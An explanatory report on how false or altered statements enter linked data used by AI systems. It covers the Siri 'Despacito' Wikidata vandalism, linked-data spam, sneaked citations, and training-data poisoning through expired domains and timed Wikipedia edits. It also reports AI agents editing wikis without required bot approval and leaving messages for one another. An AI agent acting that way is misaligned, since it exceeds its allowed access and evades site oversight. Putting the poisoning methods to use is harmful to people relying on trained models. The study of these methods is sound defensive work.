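# Verifying the integrity of web-scale linked data used by AI systems and automated algorithms

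## What is linked data, and what does it mean to check its integrity?

Linked data is structured data that publishers put on the web as short statements about things, each named by a web-style address. The addresses work across sites, so a statement in one dataset can refer to a thing that another dataset describes, and a program can follow the link and combine the two. Search engines, voice assistants, logic programs and language models take in millions or billions of these statements, mostly without anyone reading them first. Verifying the data can mean checking that it has not changed since its publisher released it, that it really comes from that publisher, or that it is true. Cryptography provides exact tests for the first two but not for truth.

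### One false statement about Bulgaria

In early October 2017, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, told iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem that it was "Despacito", a Puerto Rican pop song. The anthem is "Mila Rodino" ("Dear Motherland"). Siri was giving the right answer again by the morning of 5 October, according to *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria* (Segarra, 2017).

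Journalists could not explain at the time why Siri had named "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem. In *Siri Believed Smash-Hit 'Despacito' Was Bulgaria's National Anthem*, iDrop News repeated a theory that the error was a glitch left over from Bing, which Apple had replaced with Google as Siri's search engine a week earlier. It also raised the possibility that someone might have edited a Wikipedia article. Google Assistant reportedly did not make the mistake. IBTimes UK reported in *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'* that Siri's answer included a short description of the song from Wikipedia. The explanation that has lasted is vandalism in Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit and a sister project of Wikipedia. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) uses the incident as its main example of why Wikidata's quality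 matters outside Wikidata.

An editor entered "Despacito" as the national anthem in Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria. Wikidata accepts most edits without prior review and keeps each one as a numbered revision (Trokhymovych and colleagues reproduce revision 593195479 as an example of vandalism to this entry). Until someone undid the edit, any program that looked up Bulgaria's anthem in Wikidata got the name of a pop song. Siri took some of its facts from Wikidata, and had taken more since iOS 11, which Apple had released that September. To answer a question about the anthem, an assistant has to match "Bulgaria" to an entry and "national anthem" to a property, look up the value and put it into a sentence, and as far as anyone can tell, Siri did all of this correctly.

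It is unclear whether Siri queried Wikidata directly or read a stored copy. If it read a copy, it could have kept giving the false anthem after the error was removed from Wikidata. iDrop News raised that possibility for an edit to Wikipedia, but could not find out how long Siri had been giving the answer before anyone noticed.

### Statements, names and graphs

Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria is both a page for people to read and a set of statements for machines. Each statement has a subject, a property and a value, as in "Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, calls this form the Resource Description Framework (RDF), and a statement in RDF is usually called a triple. W3C's *Candidate Recommendation Snapshot* (2026), the draft of RDF version 1.2, defines an RDF graph as a set of triples.

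Suppose an archive in Sofia publishes a small dataset about anthems. In one of the text formats for RDF, it could look like this:

```
ex:songbook {
    ex:Bulgaria      wdt:P85       ex:MilaRodino .
    ex:MilaRodino    ex:composer   _:b1 .
    _:b1             ex:name       "Tsvetan Radoslavov" .
    ex:Bulgaria      owl:sameAs    wd:Q219 .
}
ex:songbook   ex:publisher   ex:SofiaArchive .
```

The example contains five statements, one per line. Most of the names in them are abbreviated IRIs, the web-style identifiers used in RDF. `wd:Q219` is short for the address of Bulgaria's entry in Wikidata, and `wdt:P85` for that of Wikidata's property "anthem". Names that start with `ex:` stand for addresses on the archive's own site. The archive can use Wikidata's property in its own statements, and this kind of reuse makes data from different sites fit together. The text in quotation marks is a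 plain value, not an identifier.

The label `_:b1` marks a blank node, which is something in the dataset that has only a temporary local label. The archive used one because it wanted to record that the anthem has a composer with a certain name, but gave the man no IRI. Another program may save the same data with `_:x7` in place of `_:b1`, which would change a hash of the file's text but not the data's meaning. Herman and Hogan (2023), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, an explanatory note for W3C, call two datasets isomorphic when relabelling the blank nodes one-to-one would make them identical.

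The braces group the first four statements into a named graph, a set of statements with its own identifier, `ex:songbook`. The last line is outside the braces, in RDF's default graph, and its subject is the named graph. A publisher can attach a source, a date or a licence to a whole set of statements this way.

The identity link, `owl:sameAs`, means that two IRIs name the same thing, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. A program that loads the archive's data together with Wikidata's can therefore combine everything the two datasets contain about Bulgaria. In October 2017, it would have included the vandalised value and ended up with two anthems for `ex:Bulgaria`, one of them from an editor unknown to the archive.

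The prefix `owl:` refers to the Web Ontology Language, in which publishers write ontologies. An ontology defines classes and properties and gives rules for what follows from them. One rule might be that the value of "anthem" is always a piece of music. A reasoner (a program that derives new statements by logical rules) would then infer from the first line of the example that `ex:MilaRodino` is a piece of music, although the archive never stated this. It would also infer, correctly, that "Despacito" is a piece of music.

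Many publishers instead write RDF as JSON-LD, which looks like the ordinary JSON that web programmers use. The first statement becomes a field called `anthem` in a record about Bulgaria, and a separate part of the document, called the context, gives the IRI that `anthem` stands for. A program needs the context to interpret the field, though a person could guess its meaning from the record alone. The context can be stored at another web address, which someone else may control.

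### Who publishes linked data, and who uses it

A knowledge graph is a large collection of statements about things and their relations. The best known is Wikidata, which started in 2012. Ford and Iliadis, in *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure*, report that it contains billions of facts that anyone can edit. DBpedia uses programs to extract statements from Wikipedia articles, largely from the fact boxes beside the text, so mistakes can come from the article or from the extraction. Scientific databases such as UniProt, a reference collection on proteins, also publish in RDF. Hose (2021), in *Knowledge Graph (R)Evolution and the Web of Data*, describes the Linked Open Data Cloud, a loose network of datasets that refer to one another, as covering government, geography, the life sciences, linguistics, media, publications and social networking.

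Ordinary websites also publish linked data. Shops, newspapers and cinemas embed machine-readable statements in their pages, such as a product's price, an article's author or a film's start time, using Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that the large search companies launched in 2011. Search engines read this markup and show parts of it in their results. Site owners write the statements themselves, often about their own goods, and no community of editors reviews the statements before they reach a consumer (any program or organisation that takes in linked data from others).

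Consumers can download a snapshot, or dump, which is a copy of the whole dataset at one moment, or they can look up a single IRI. They can also send a query to a server that the publisher runs, usually in SPARQL, the query language for RDF. One query may combine data from several such servers. Hose argues in a position paper that research on these queries treats the datasets as fixed and always available, when in practice they change, disappear and contradict one another's links, and that earlier versions and records of origin are almost entirely missing. Hose builds systems meant to fix these problems, but the lack of old versions does make it hard to find out what a program read last month.

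Trokhymovych and colleagues list search engines, the assistants Alexa and Siri, AI models, bots, scripts and more than 300 language editions of Wikipedia among the users of Wikidata. Ford and Iliadis name Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that retrieve facts from Wikidata and pass them on. Automated fact-checkers also rely on it. Saez-Trumper (2019), in *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia*, points out that these systems test claims against Wikipedia and especially Wikidata as ground truth, which makes the two sites attractive targets for attack. If the reference data contains a false statement, the checker will accept false claims that agree with it and flag true claims that contradict it.

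People can inspect little of this data because it changes so quickly. Wikidata receives about 10 edits per second, or about 864,000 a day, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues. Volunteers called patrollers look for vandalism, using software that ranks edits by how suspicious they seem. Even if a patroller could judge an edit in ten seconds, checking every edit would take 100 patrollers on duty at all times. Few other linked datasets have patrollers.

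### Unchanged, genuine, documented, true

Four properties of data are easy to confuse. Data has *integrity* if it has not changed since a given moment, or since its publisher released it. It has *authenticity* if it comes from the party listed as its source. Its *provenance* is the record of where it came from, who made it and how they processed it. A statement in the data has *truth* if it describes the world correctly.

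The word "authenticity" has more than one meaning. Saez-Trumper, writing about disinformation, equates it with truth, so a false news story is inauthentic whoever wrote it. In computer security, a message is authentic if it really comes from its stated sender, even if its contents are false. Someone with the first meaning in mind who reads that a dataset has passed an authenticity check of the security kind will conclude that the data are true, when the check established only where they came from.

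The statement about Bulgaria shows how the four differ, because it was false even though its integrity, authenticity and provenance may all have been sound. Nobody has suggested that the value changed between Wikidata and Siri. If Siri received exactly what Wikidata held, the data had integrity. It also had authenticity, because it came from Wikidata, the intended source. For provenance, Wikidata's revision history records which account or network address made an edit, when, and what it changed. That record can be complete and accurate even when the edit is vandalism. The person who asked Siri didn't see the record, but it existed.

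Provenance arguably should have cast doubt on the edit, since a stranger's edit that cites no source deserves less trust than one that cites a government website. Wikipedia works on roughly this principle, and its verifiability policy requires that readers can trace information to a reliable source. But Saez-Trumper observes that such policies rely on the sources to judge quality and credibility. A good record of origin helps a consumer decide whom to believe, but that belief can still be wrong. The anthem is also an easy case, because Bulgaria has a law on the matter. For controversial topics, there may be no agreed fact to check a statement against.

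### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data of any size. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one statement or a full copy of Wikidata. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter produces a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. Two different inputs could in principle share a hash, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair for SHA-256. A consumer who noted the hash of a dataset in January can compute it again in June and compare the two to see whether anything changed. In one use that Herman and Hogan describe, a small device sends its data to remote storage and keeps only the hash, so that it can check later, using few resources, that everything arrived and stayed intact.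 In another, two services compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same list of transactions without showing each other the list. The same set of RDF statements can exist in several file formats and with different blank-node labels, and each version of the file has its own hash. Canonicalization solves this problem by rewriting the data in one standard form before the hash is computed.

If a dataset and its hash sit on the same server, an intruder who alters the dataset can replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of keys, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a matching public key that anyone can have. The publisher computes the hash of the data and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then recompute the hash and use the public key to test whether the signature matches it. The test fails if the data has changed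 or if somebody signed with a different key, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key. A valid signature therefore establishes integrity, and also authenticity if the consumer knows whose public key it is. Herman and Hogan mention verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates whose readers need to know who issued them and whether anyone has tampered with them. However, anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures. And if the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikidata, had routinely signed its entries, the vandalised entry for Bulgaria would have carried a valid signature that identified Wikimedia as the publisher but didn't identify the editor who wrote it.

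### Why nothing contradicted "Despacito"

RDF's design makes it surprisingly hard for a machine to detect that a dataset lists a pop song as a country's anthem. Anyone may publish a statement about anything, using anyone's IRIs, and no central authority decides which statements count. Logic on the web therefore works under the *open-world assumption*, which treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false. If a linked dataset contains no anthem for Bulgaria, the country may well have one that the publisher has not yet entered. An airline's booking system works under the opposite assumption, so if it lists no flight from Sofia to Oslo on Tuesday, there is none.

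The assumption suits the web, where every dataset is incomplete, but it rules out several obvious ways to detect false statements. A consumer who finds "Despacito" only in Wikidata cannot reject it for that reason, since many true statements also appear in only one dataset. Two anthems for one country are not a contradiction either, since New Zealand has two.

Suppose an ontology contains the rule that a country has at most one anthem, and a reasoner finds both "Mila Rodino" and "Despacito" listed for the same country. The reasoner infers that they are the same song rather than reporting an error. Different IRIs may name the same thing (`owl:sameAs` is used to state this), so treating the two as one satisfies the rule. A contradiction appears only if somebody has also stated that the two songs are different. Publishers rarely include such statements because there would be too many to write.

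A consumer can instead treat its own copy of the data as complete, so that a second anthem counts as an error. This catches some vandalism, but it also flags true statements, since Bulgaria has had four anthems since 1886 and a carefully compiled dataset may list them all, with dates. When the rule flags two values, it doesn't identify which one is wrong. And if the editor overwrites "Mila Rodino" rather than adding a second value, the data contains only one anthem and the rule flags nothing.

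## How do false statements get into large linked datasets?

The vandal who gave Bulgaria a pop song for an anthem typed it straight into Wikidata. People who can't or won't edit Wikidata have other options. They can publish false statements about Bulgaria on a site of their own, using Wikidata's IRI for the country. A shop can put false markup in its own pages, and a publisher can send false records to a registry that accepts them on trust. In each case the statement is false from the start, so a later check that nobody has changed the data will find nothing wrong. (Correct data can also go bad after publication, for instance when a domain expires and a stranger buys it.)

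### Edits to open knowledge bases

A Wikidata editor can change a value, as with the anthem, or change the label that programs display for an entry. A false edit causes harm if a consumer reads the entry before a patroller undoes it.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that Wikipedia editors catch many hoax articles quickly. This may not be true of Wikidata, because few people ever open the page behind a Wikidata value, and a bare value has no clumsy prose to make them suspicious.

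### Claims about other people's resources

In September 2009 the developer Ian Davis, in *Linked Data Spam Vectors*, described seven ways to exploit RDF's openness for advertising. The imaginary spammer in the post sells Wensleydale cheese. Five of the methods need only a statement or two, shown here slightly shortened:

| Method | Example statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False labelling | `dbpedia:London rdfs:label "Buy more Wensleydale"` | Programs show the slogan where London's name should be |
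| Misdirection | `dbpedia:London rdfs:seeAlso ex:buycheese` | A "see also" link on London leads to the shop |
| Schema pollution | `dc:title rdfs:label "Lowest Wensleydale prices"` | The slogan replaces the word "title" beside every title |
| Identity assumption | `ex:cheese owl:sameAs dbpedia:The_Beatles` | Programs merge the advertisement into the entry for the Beatles |
| Misattribution | `ex:quote dc:creator "Sergey Brin"` | Google's co-founder appears to endorse the cheese |

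The other two methods depend on how addresses work. In "bait and switch", the spammer's server sends harmless data to programs and an advertisement to anyone who opens the same address in a browser. In "data URI embedding", the spammer packs a small web page into the address itself, so clicking what looks like an identifier opens an advertisement.

All seven target people who will eventually look at a screen. False facts can spread the same way, and a false identity link would harm a reasoner more than a slogan would.

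Three years later, Davis co-wrote *Spamming in Linked Data* (Hasnain, Al-Bakri and colleagues, 2012), which defines linked data spam as deliberately misleading data or links published for financial gain. This definition excludes ordinary vandalism and propaganda. The paper adds four methods. A spammer can write a false description of a whole dataset, for example that it covers computer science, so that programs looking for such data select it. A spammer can also give a fake entry the homepage of a real person. Ontologies often treat a homepage as belonging to only one person, so a reasoner concludes that the two entries are the same, even without an `owl:sameAs` link. The other two methods are false display instructions and false class definitions, such as a rule that every person is a buyer of the spammer's product.

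A linked-data spammer has to wait for a program to fetch the data, whereas an email spammer can send messages directly to people. Hasnain and colleagues therefore expected linked-data spammers to target the places where programs look for data, such as directories of vocabularies and lists of recently updated pages. A program that fetches false statements may then combine them with good ones without human involvement.

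### Spam hidden in a copy of a known dataset

An RDF graph is a set, so a statement that occurs twice counts once. Davis saw that a spammer could use this to hide spam. The spammer takes a copy of DBpedia, adds some spam and publishes the result. Someone looking through the file will almost certainly see only familiar DBpedia statements. A program that already has DBpedia will discard those as duplicates and add only the spam.

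Suppose the copy has a billion genuine statements and a thousand false ones. A person who inspects a thousand statements at random has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a false one, yet the program takes in all thousand false statements and nothing else. The consumer can make the false statements easier to find by subtracting the known dataset from the new one before loading it, then inspecting only the remainder. This works best if both copies come from the same release. Otherwise, the remainder also contains ordinary updates, and statements with relabelled blank nodes will look new when they aren't.

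In June 2023 a former director of Wikimedia Russia launched Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia that its editors alter to comply with Russian law. It resembles Davis's copy, though it consists of encyclopedia articles and its makers did not hide what they were doing. Trokhymovych and colleagues started from the titles of about 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles, used revision numbers to find the Wikipedia version each Ruwiki page was copied from, and compared the texts. They did not examine articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. The editors had left 97.33% of the articles unchanged and edited 33,664, or 1.75%. But they had chosen popular subjects, and the originals of the edited articles received about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views.

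About 44% of the changes concerned territory, sanctions or the vocabulary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Not all of these changes are strictly false statements, since replacing a word or deleting a source can mislead without asserting anything untrue. Ruwiki's founder has announced a plan to train language models on its text, but the study doesn't establish that any model has used it.

### Which predictions came true

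Davis argued that successful information systems attract spammers, so linked data, which had almost no spam, could not yet be a success. Google and Yahoo had just begun to read RDFa, a way of embedding RDF statements in web pages, and Davis expected this to bring spam within twelve months. The following July, Light (2010) wrote on a W3C mailing list that publishers of linked data were "wide open" to it. But Davis's timing was wrong, as Hasnain and colleagues still called the attacks hypothetical in 2012. They had to make their own spam so that researchers would have something to test filters on, and they mixed it into a real crawl of about 16,000 statements until it made up 4% of the total.

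The general forecast has proved more accurate than the list of methods. People did supply false data once large consumers gave them a reason to, but mostly in shop markup and citation records, where they could make money or advance their careers. The vandalised anthem resembles false labelling, except that the vandal wasn't selling anything. The false citations described below, which credit authors with references they never made, closely resemble misattribution. Neither Davis nor Hasnain and colleagues give a real case of spam through false identity links, probably because hardly anyone browses raw linked data and would see an advertisement there.

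### False markup on ordinary web pages

Schema.org markup is different because it does have an audience. Suppose a shop adds these statements to the code of a page that sells a kettle:

```
ex:kettle   schema:aggregateRating   _:r .
_:r         schema:ratingValue       "4.9" .
_:r         schema:reviewCount       "1240" .
```

A search engine that accepts the ratings in a shop's markup can show a row of stars beside the shop's link, which may attract customers. Visitors to the page don't see the markup. The data has integrity and authenticity even if the shop has never had a review.

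Hasnain and colleagues mention false markup only briefly, as a way to deceive ranking algorithms, and don't measure it. Google's policies suggest that the problem is real. Google forbids markup about content that visitors cannot see, and can withdraw enhanced results from sites that break this rule. In September 2019 it also stopped showing stars for reviews that a business publishes about itself on its own site. None of this shows how much markup is false, and the proportion may well differ a lot between, say, film times and product ratings.

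Comparing the markup with the visible page will expose the kettle's invented rating if no reviews appear there, but not if the shop prints the same rating on the page. Comparing data with its source works much better for scholarly citations, because the published article is the definitive record of what it cites.

### Citations that no article contains

Publishers of scholarly articles register each one with an agency, usually Crossref, which issues a permanent identifier called a DOI. Most publishers send Crossref the article's list of references along with its title and authors. Each entry is a statement that one article cites another. Citation databases such as Dimensions collect these records and count the citations, and universities and funders use the counts to judge researchers. Crossref says in its published principles that "we don't curate or clean up the metadata in any way".

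In May 2022, researchers noticed an article from the publisher Hindawi that had 107 citations, although it had been online for less than two months and downloaded only 62 times. Google Scholar listed no citations for it. Most of the 107 came from three journals of the Indian publisher Technoscience Academy, but when the researchers opened the supposedly citing articles, the Hindawi article was not among their references. The citations existed only in Crossref's records. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name.

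To find out how common it was in the three journals, they counted the references to be found for each article in three places: on the publisher's website, at Crossref and in Dimensions. They then calculated

δ = R − S

where S is the number of references in the article itself and R the number in the database. If δ is positive, the database has at least that many references that don't belong there. If it is negative, at least that many have gone missing.

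These are minimum figures because surplus and missing references cancel out in the count. One article had 7 references on the publisher's website, 47 at Crossref and 13 in Dimensions, so δ for Dimensions is 6. But all 13 references in Dimensions were false, and all 7 genuine ones had disappeared. δ can even be 0 when every reference in a list is wrong.

Besançon and colleagues applied the method to 3,506 articles, which contained 60,635 references between them:

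| | Crossref | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| References in the database | 65,836 | 36,939 |
| Articles with surplus references | 230 | 120 |
| Surplus references (minimum) | 5,978 | 1,016 |
| Articles with missing references | 73 | 3,184 |
| Missing references (minimum) | 777 | 24,712 |

At least 9% of the references at Crossref were therefore surplus. Some look like the result of carelessness rather than fraud. The publisher had registered one article's list of 150 references twice and another's list of 27 four times. Dimensions kept at most one copy of each repeated reference, so these duplicates didn't inflate anyone's citation count. Other surplus references are hard to explain as accidents. Two scholars gained 3,103 and 1,564 extra citations, and some of the other extra citations went to Technoscience Academy's own journals. Dimensions had also lost about 41% of the genuine references,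 which suggests that ordinary processing can distort a citation database more than manipulation does, though it doesn't favour anyone.

Crossref's Ginny Hendricks told Retraction Watch (2023) that this was the first the organisation had heard of sneaked references. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) later reported a larger case, with 80,205 sneaked references in records from the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, all citing the journal itself. They affected 2,782 papers, an average of about 29 references each. Times Higher Education's *Open-access journal sanctioned over metadata ‘manipulations’* (2025) reports that one paper gained 6,059 citations this way and that some of the false citations reached citation databases. The journal blamed a clerical mistake. Crossref, whose staff had worked on the study, concluded that the journal had intended to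 manipulate the record and began to revoke its membership. It is unclear whether the revocation went through. The journal's name does not appear in a copy of Crossref's public list of revoked members whose latest entries date from February 2025.

An organisation that used the data gave the first warning in the 2025 case, according to Crossref's *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature*. Crossref's data scientists then helped the researchers test automatic methods that compare the registered references with the PDF of the article. Crossref says it has seen no evidence of a large-scale problem, but Times Higher Education reports that the study found more than a million papers with at least five more references in their metadata than in their bibliographies. Both could be true if most of the surplus comes from repeated lists like the ones at Technoscience Academy. Counting references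 can't show whether it does, because a count doesn't distinguish repeated references from invented ones.

A digital signature would not have helped in either case, since the publishers were entitled to register these records.

### Wikimedia's year: a script, a photo archive and AI agents

On 5 March 2026, Wikimedia Foundation staff accidentally activated a malicious script while reviewing user scripts, the small programs that volunteers write to customise Wikimedia's sites. According to the Foundation's statement, reposted in *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026), the script was active for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers coordinate Wikimedia's projects. Staff restored the pages, blocked all editing for about two hours and turned off user scripts for most of the day. They found no permanent damage. AUSCERT's *Week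 in review* (2026) dates the script's upload to March 2024.

Outside estimates of the damage are larger. VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki* repeats the news site BleepingComputer's figure of about 3,996 altered pages. Neither account mentions a false fact in Wikidata or a consumer that picked one up. The incident matters here mostly because a similar script could make edits through a trusted volunteer's account. Those edits would carry the volunteer's name in the revision history, and a patroller who ranks edits by the editor's reputation would check them last.

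Wikimedia Commons, the free archive of images and recordings that Wikipedia draws on, raises a concern about which material is available, even when each file is accurate. Spider's Web's *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, reports claims that Marcin Żabiński, an adviser to Poland's foreign ministry on disinformation, made to the news agency PAP. According to Żabiński, a search of Commons for material about Crimea leads largely to Russian sources, including official recordings of rallies for annexation and of the signing ceremony. The article's title refers to a "flood of lies", but its argument is about selection. A photograph of a rally can have the right date, place and author and still mislead if the archive offers little about the occupation's victims. The article warns that AI systems will absorb this picture of events,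 but it gives no count of the files and no example of a system that has done so, and it does not show that false content reached a consumer of the data.

The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that AI agents could make misleading edits at scale in future. In October 2026 it published an investigation into agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without the disclosure and approval that the rules require of bots. Some of the edits tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. According to the Foundation's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all the edits were tests, none were on pages that general readers see, and there was no evidence that anyone compromised the Foundation's systems or data. The agents therefore do not appear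 to have given any reader a false fact.

The agents may have affected consumers of Wikidata indirectly. They sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's public query service, and the Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. During the outage, six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). If a volunteer had corrected a vandalised value that morning, those servers could have kept supplying the false one until the next day. No report identifies a case where this happened.

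Agents have written far more on smaller wikis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports close to 30 more on a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. The agents were leaving messages and links for one another, not making false claims about programming or chemistry. Still, they used DseWiki for roughly two months, long enough for a site with few active volunteers to collect a lot of unwanted material, which could as easily have been false facts.

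### Vandals, spammers, campaigns and mistakes

People who put false statements into linked data want different things, and this affects how long the statements last and what gives them away.

| | Motive | Persistence | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | Amusement or spite | Often short on pages that volunteers watch | Easy once a person looks, because the value is often absurd |
| Spam | Money or professional advantage | As long as it pays | Moderate, if there is a human-readable original to compare |
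| Organised campaign | Political influence | Months or years, with new material after removals | Hard from single statements, easier from patterns across many |
| Honest error | None | Until somebody complains, and again whenever the faulty program runs | Often easy, because the same mistake recurs in a regular form |

A vandal usually wants people to notice an edit, and once they do, somebody removes it. Siri's answer about the anthem became news, which was probably the most the vandal could have hoped for, but the attention also ended the prank. The sneaked references, by contrast, brought benefits only as long as nobody read the records. They only had to be countable, so it didn't matter whether a human reader would believe them. They were discovered because one article had more citations than downloads.

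Campaigns are harder to catch because their individual statements can be plausible, or even true. Ruwiki's editors stood out for their working hours, a pattern visible only across many edits. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that 53% of Ruwiki edits fell on weekdays between 08:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% for Russian Wikipedia, and that there was little activity at weekends. Other campaigns skip databases and plant articles on the open web for chatbots to repeat.

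AI agents don't fit neatly into the table. The ones on DseWiki left clutter as a by-product of some other task and weren't trying to deceive readers. An agent's operator may also see nothing wrong with what it does. Gizmodo reports that the operator of an agent banned from Wikipedia called the ban an "overreaction".

It is often impossible to tell from the data whether a false statement was deliberate. A surplus reference at Crossref looks the same whether a publisher planted it or a faulty script attached it to the wrong article. A data user can discard the reference without knowing the cause, but the cause affects how many of the publisher's other records need checking. They all do if the publisher was cheating, whereas records that a faulty script never touched are probably fine.

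## How can data change between publication and use?

Data that was correct when it was published can be wrong by the time a program reads it. The web address it came from may have a new owner, or a program may have copied the page into a snapshot during the few minutes before a vandal's edit was reversed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of several well-known AI training datasets an attacker could alter in these ways. Earlier research on data poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could get false data into a dataset, and studied the effects.

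In *split-view poisoning*, someone changes the content at a listed address after the dataset's maker has seen it, so later users get something different. In *frontrunning*, someone makes an edit just before a snapshot, which keeps the edit even after volunteers undo it on the live site. The datasets in the study consist of pictures and encyclopedia articles, but linked data is open to both attacks because its statements depend on definitions at addresses that can change owners, and many consumers use snapshots of Wikidata and DBpedia.

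### Buying the domains behind a list of images

Many large image datasets contain the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million addresses, each with a caption. Storing the images would be expensive, and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems, so anyone training a model on LAION-400M has to download the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the list was published.

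Site owners rent their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the name. The new owner can then choose which picture the server returns, but can't edit the dataset's list of links or its captions.

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy, starting with the domains that hosted the most images per dollar.

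| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
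| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

(The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%.) For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already exposed on the day it came out, because compiling it took nearly a year and some of the domains expired during that time.

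This kind of attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone still did, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests and answered each one with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled in that dataset and at least half of its requests were for those addresses. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

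They also tested whether so few images could affect a model, using altered copies on their own machines. To make a model mistake a certain picture for an apple, they chose 1,000 captions that mentioned apples, all on domains they could have bought, and replaced the image for each caption with that picture. A thousand images is about 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The trained model mislabeled six of the ten pictures they tested. In a second test, they paired harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, and the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then blocked about nine out of ten. The success rates are rough because they come from one training run with ten targets for each test. That run also combined all the attacks, so the model saw up to 20,000 altered images.

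An outsider may be able to change a page's content without buying its domain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comment sections, where strangers can add text, on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled web pages.

### An edit caught in a snapshot

Wikipedia asks people who want its full text to download a dump instead of crawling the site. At the time of the study, Wikimedia made a dump of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next dump. However, the dump program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could roughly predict when it would reach a given article and insert false text shortly before then. Reverting the edit later corrects only the live page, and people may keep using the dump for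 years.

For the attack to work on an article, the edit has to come before the program copies it, and nobody may revert the edit in between. Carlini and colleagues averaged these two conditions over all articles. In simplified notation, the share of articles that an attacker could poison is

share = (1/N) × Σ bᵢ × (1 − rᵢ)

where N is the number of articles, bᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes in time and 0 if it comes too late, and rᵢ is the probability that somebody reverts it before the program copies the article. Suppose there are four articles. Two of the edits come too late, and the other two have a 50% and an 80% chance of being reverted. The share is then (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4, or 17.5%. Editing earlier makes it less likely that the edit misses the dump but gives volunteers more time to revert it. With the best compromise between the two, the estimate for English Wikipedia was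 6.5%.

The 6.5% figure makes more sense as the average chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the dump than as the share of Wikipedia one attacker could have poisoned. Poisoning that much would take hundreds of thousands of edits, and the researchers say Wikimedia's limits on editing speed and its blocking of vandals would probably keep an attacker well below it. The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, and inferred how fast volunteers react from 18 months of edit comments. They chose the best compromise with hindsight, which favours the attacker, but they also assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the copying time was uncertain and allowed only one attempt per article.

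Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 other language editions, 22 had a higher estimate than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Dumps of smaller editions take less time and vary less from one to the next, so their timing is easier to predict.

### Vocabularies on domains that can lapse

Suppose the archive in Sofia describes its anthems with a vocabulary that a university project published on its own domain. The project ends, nobody renews the domain, and a stranger buys it and puts a different ontology at the old address. A program that loads the archive's data and fetches the definitions will now derive different facts from it, although the archive's file hasn't changed and its hash still matches. If the file is JSON-LD and its context is hosted on the same domain, the stranger can also change what the field names mean.

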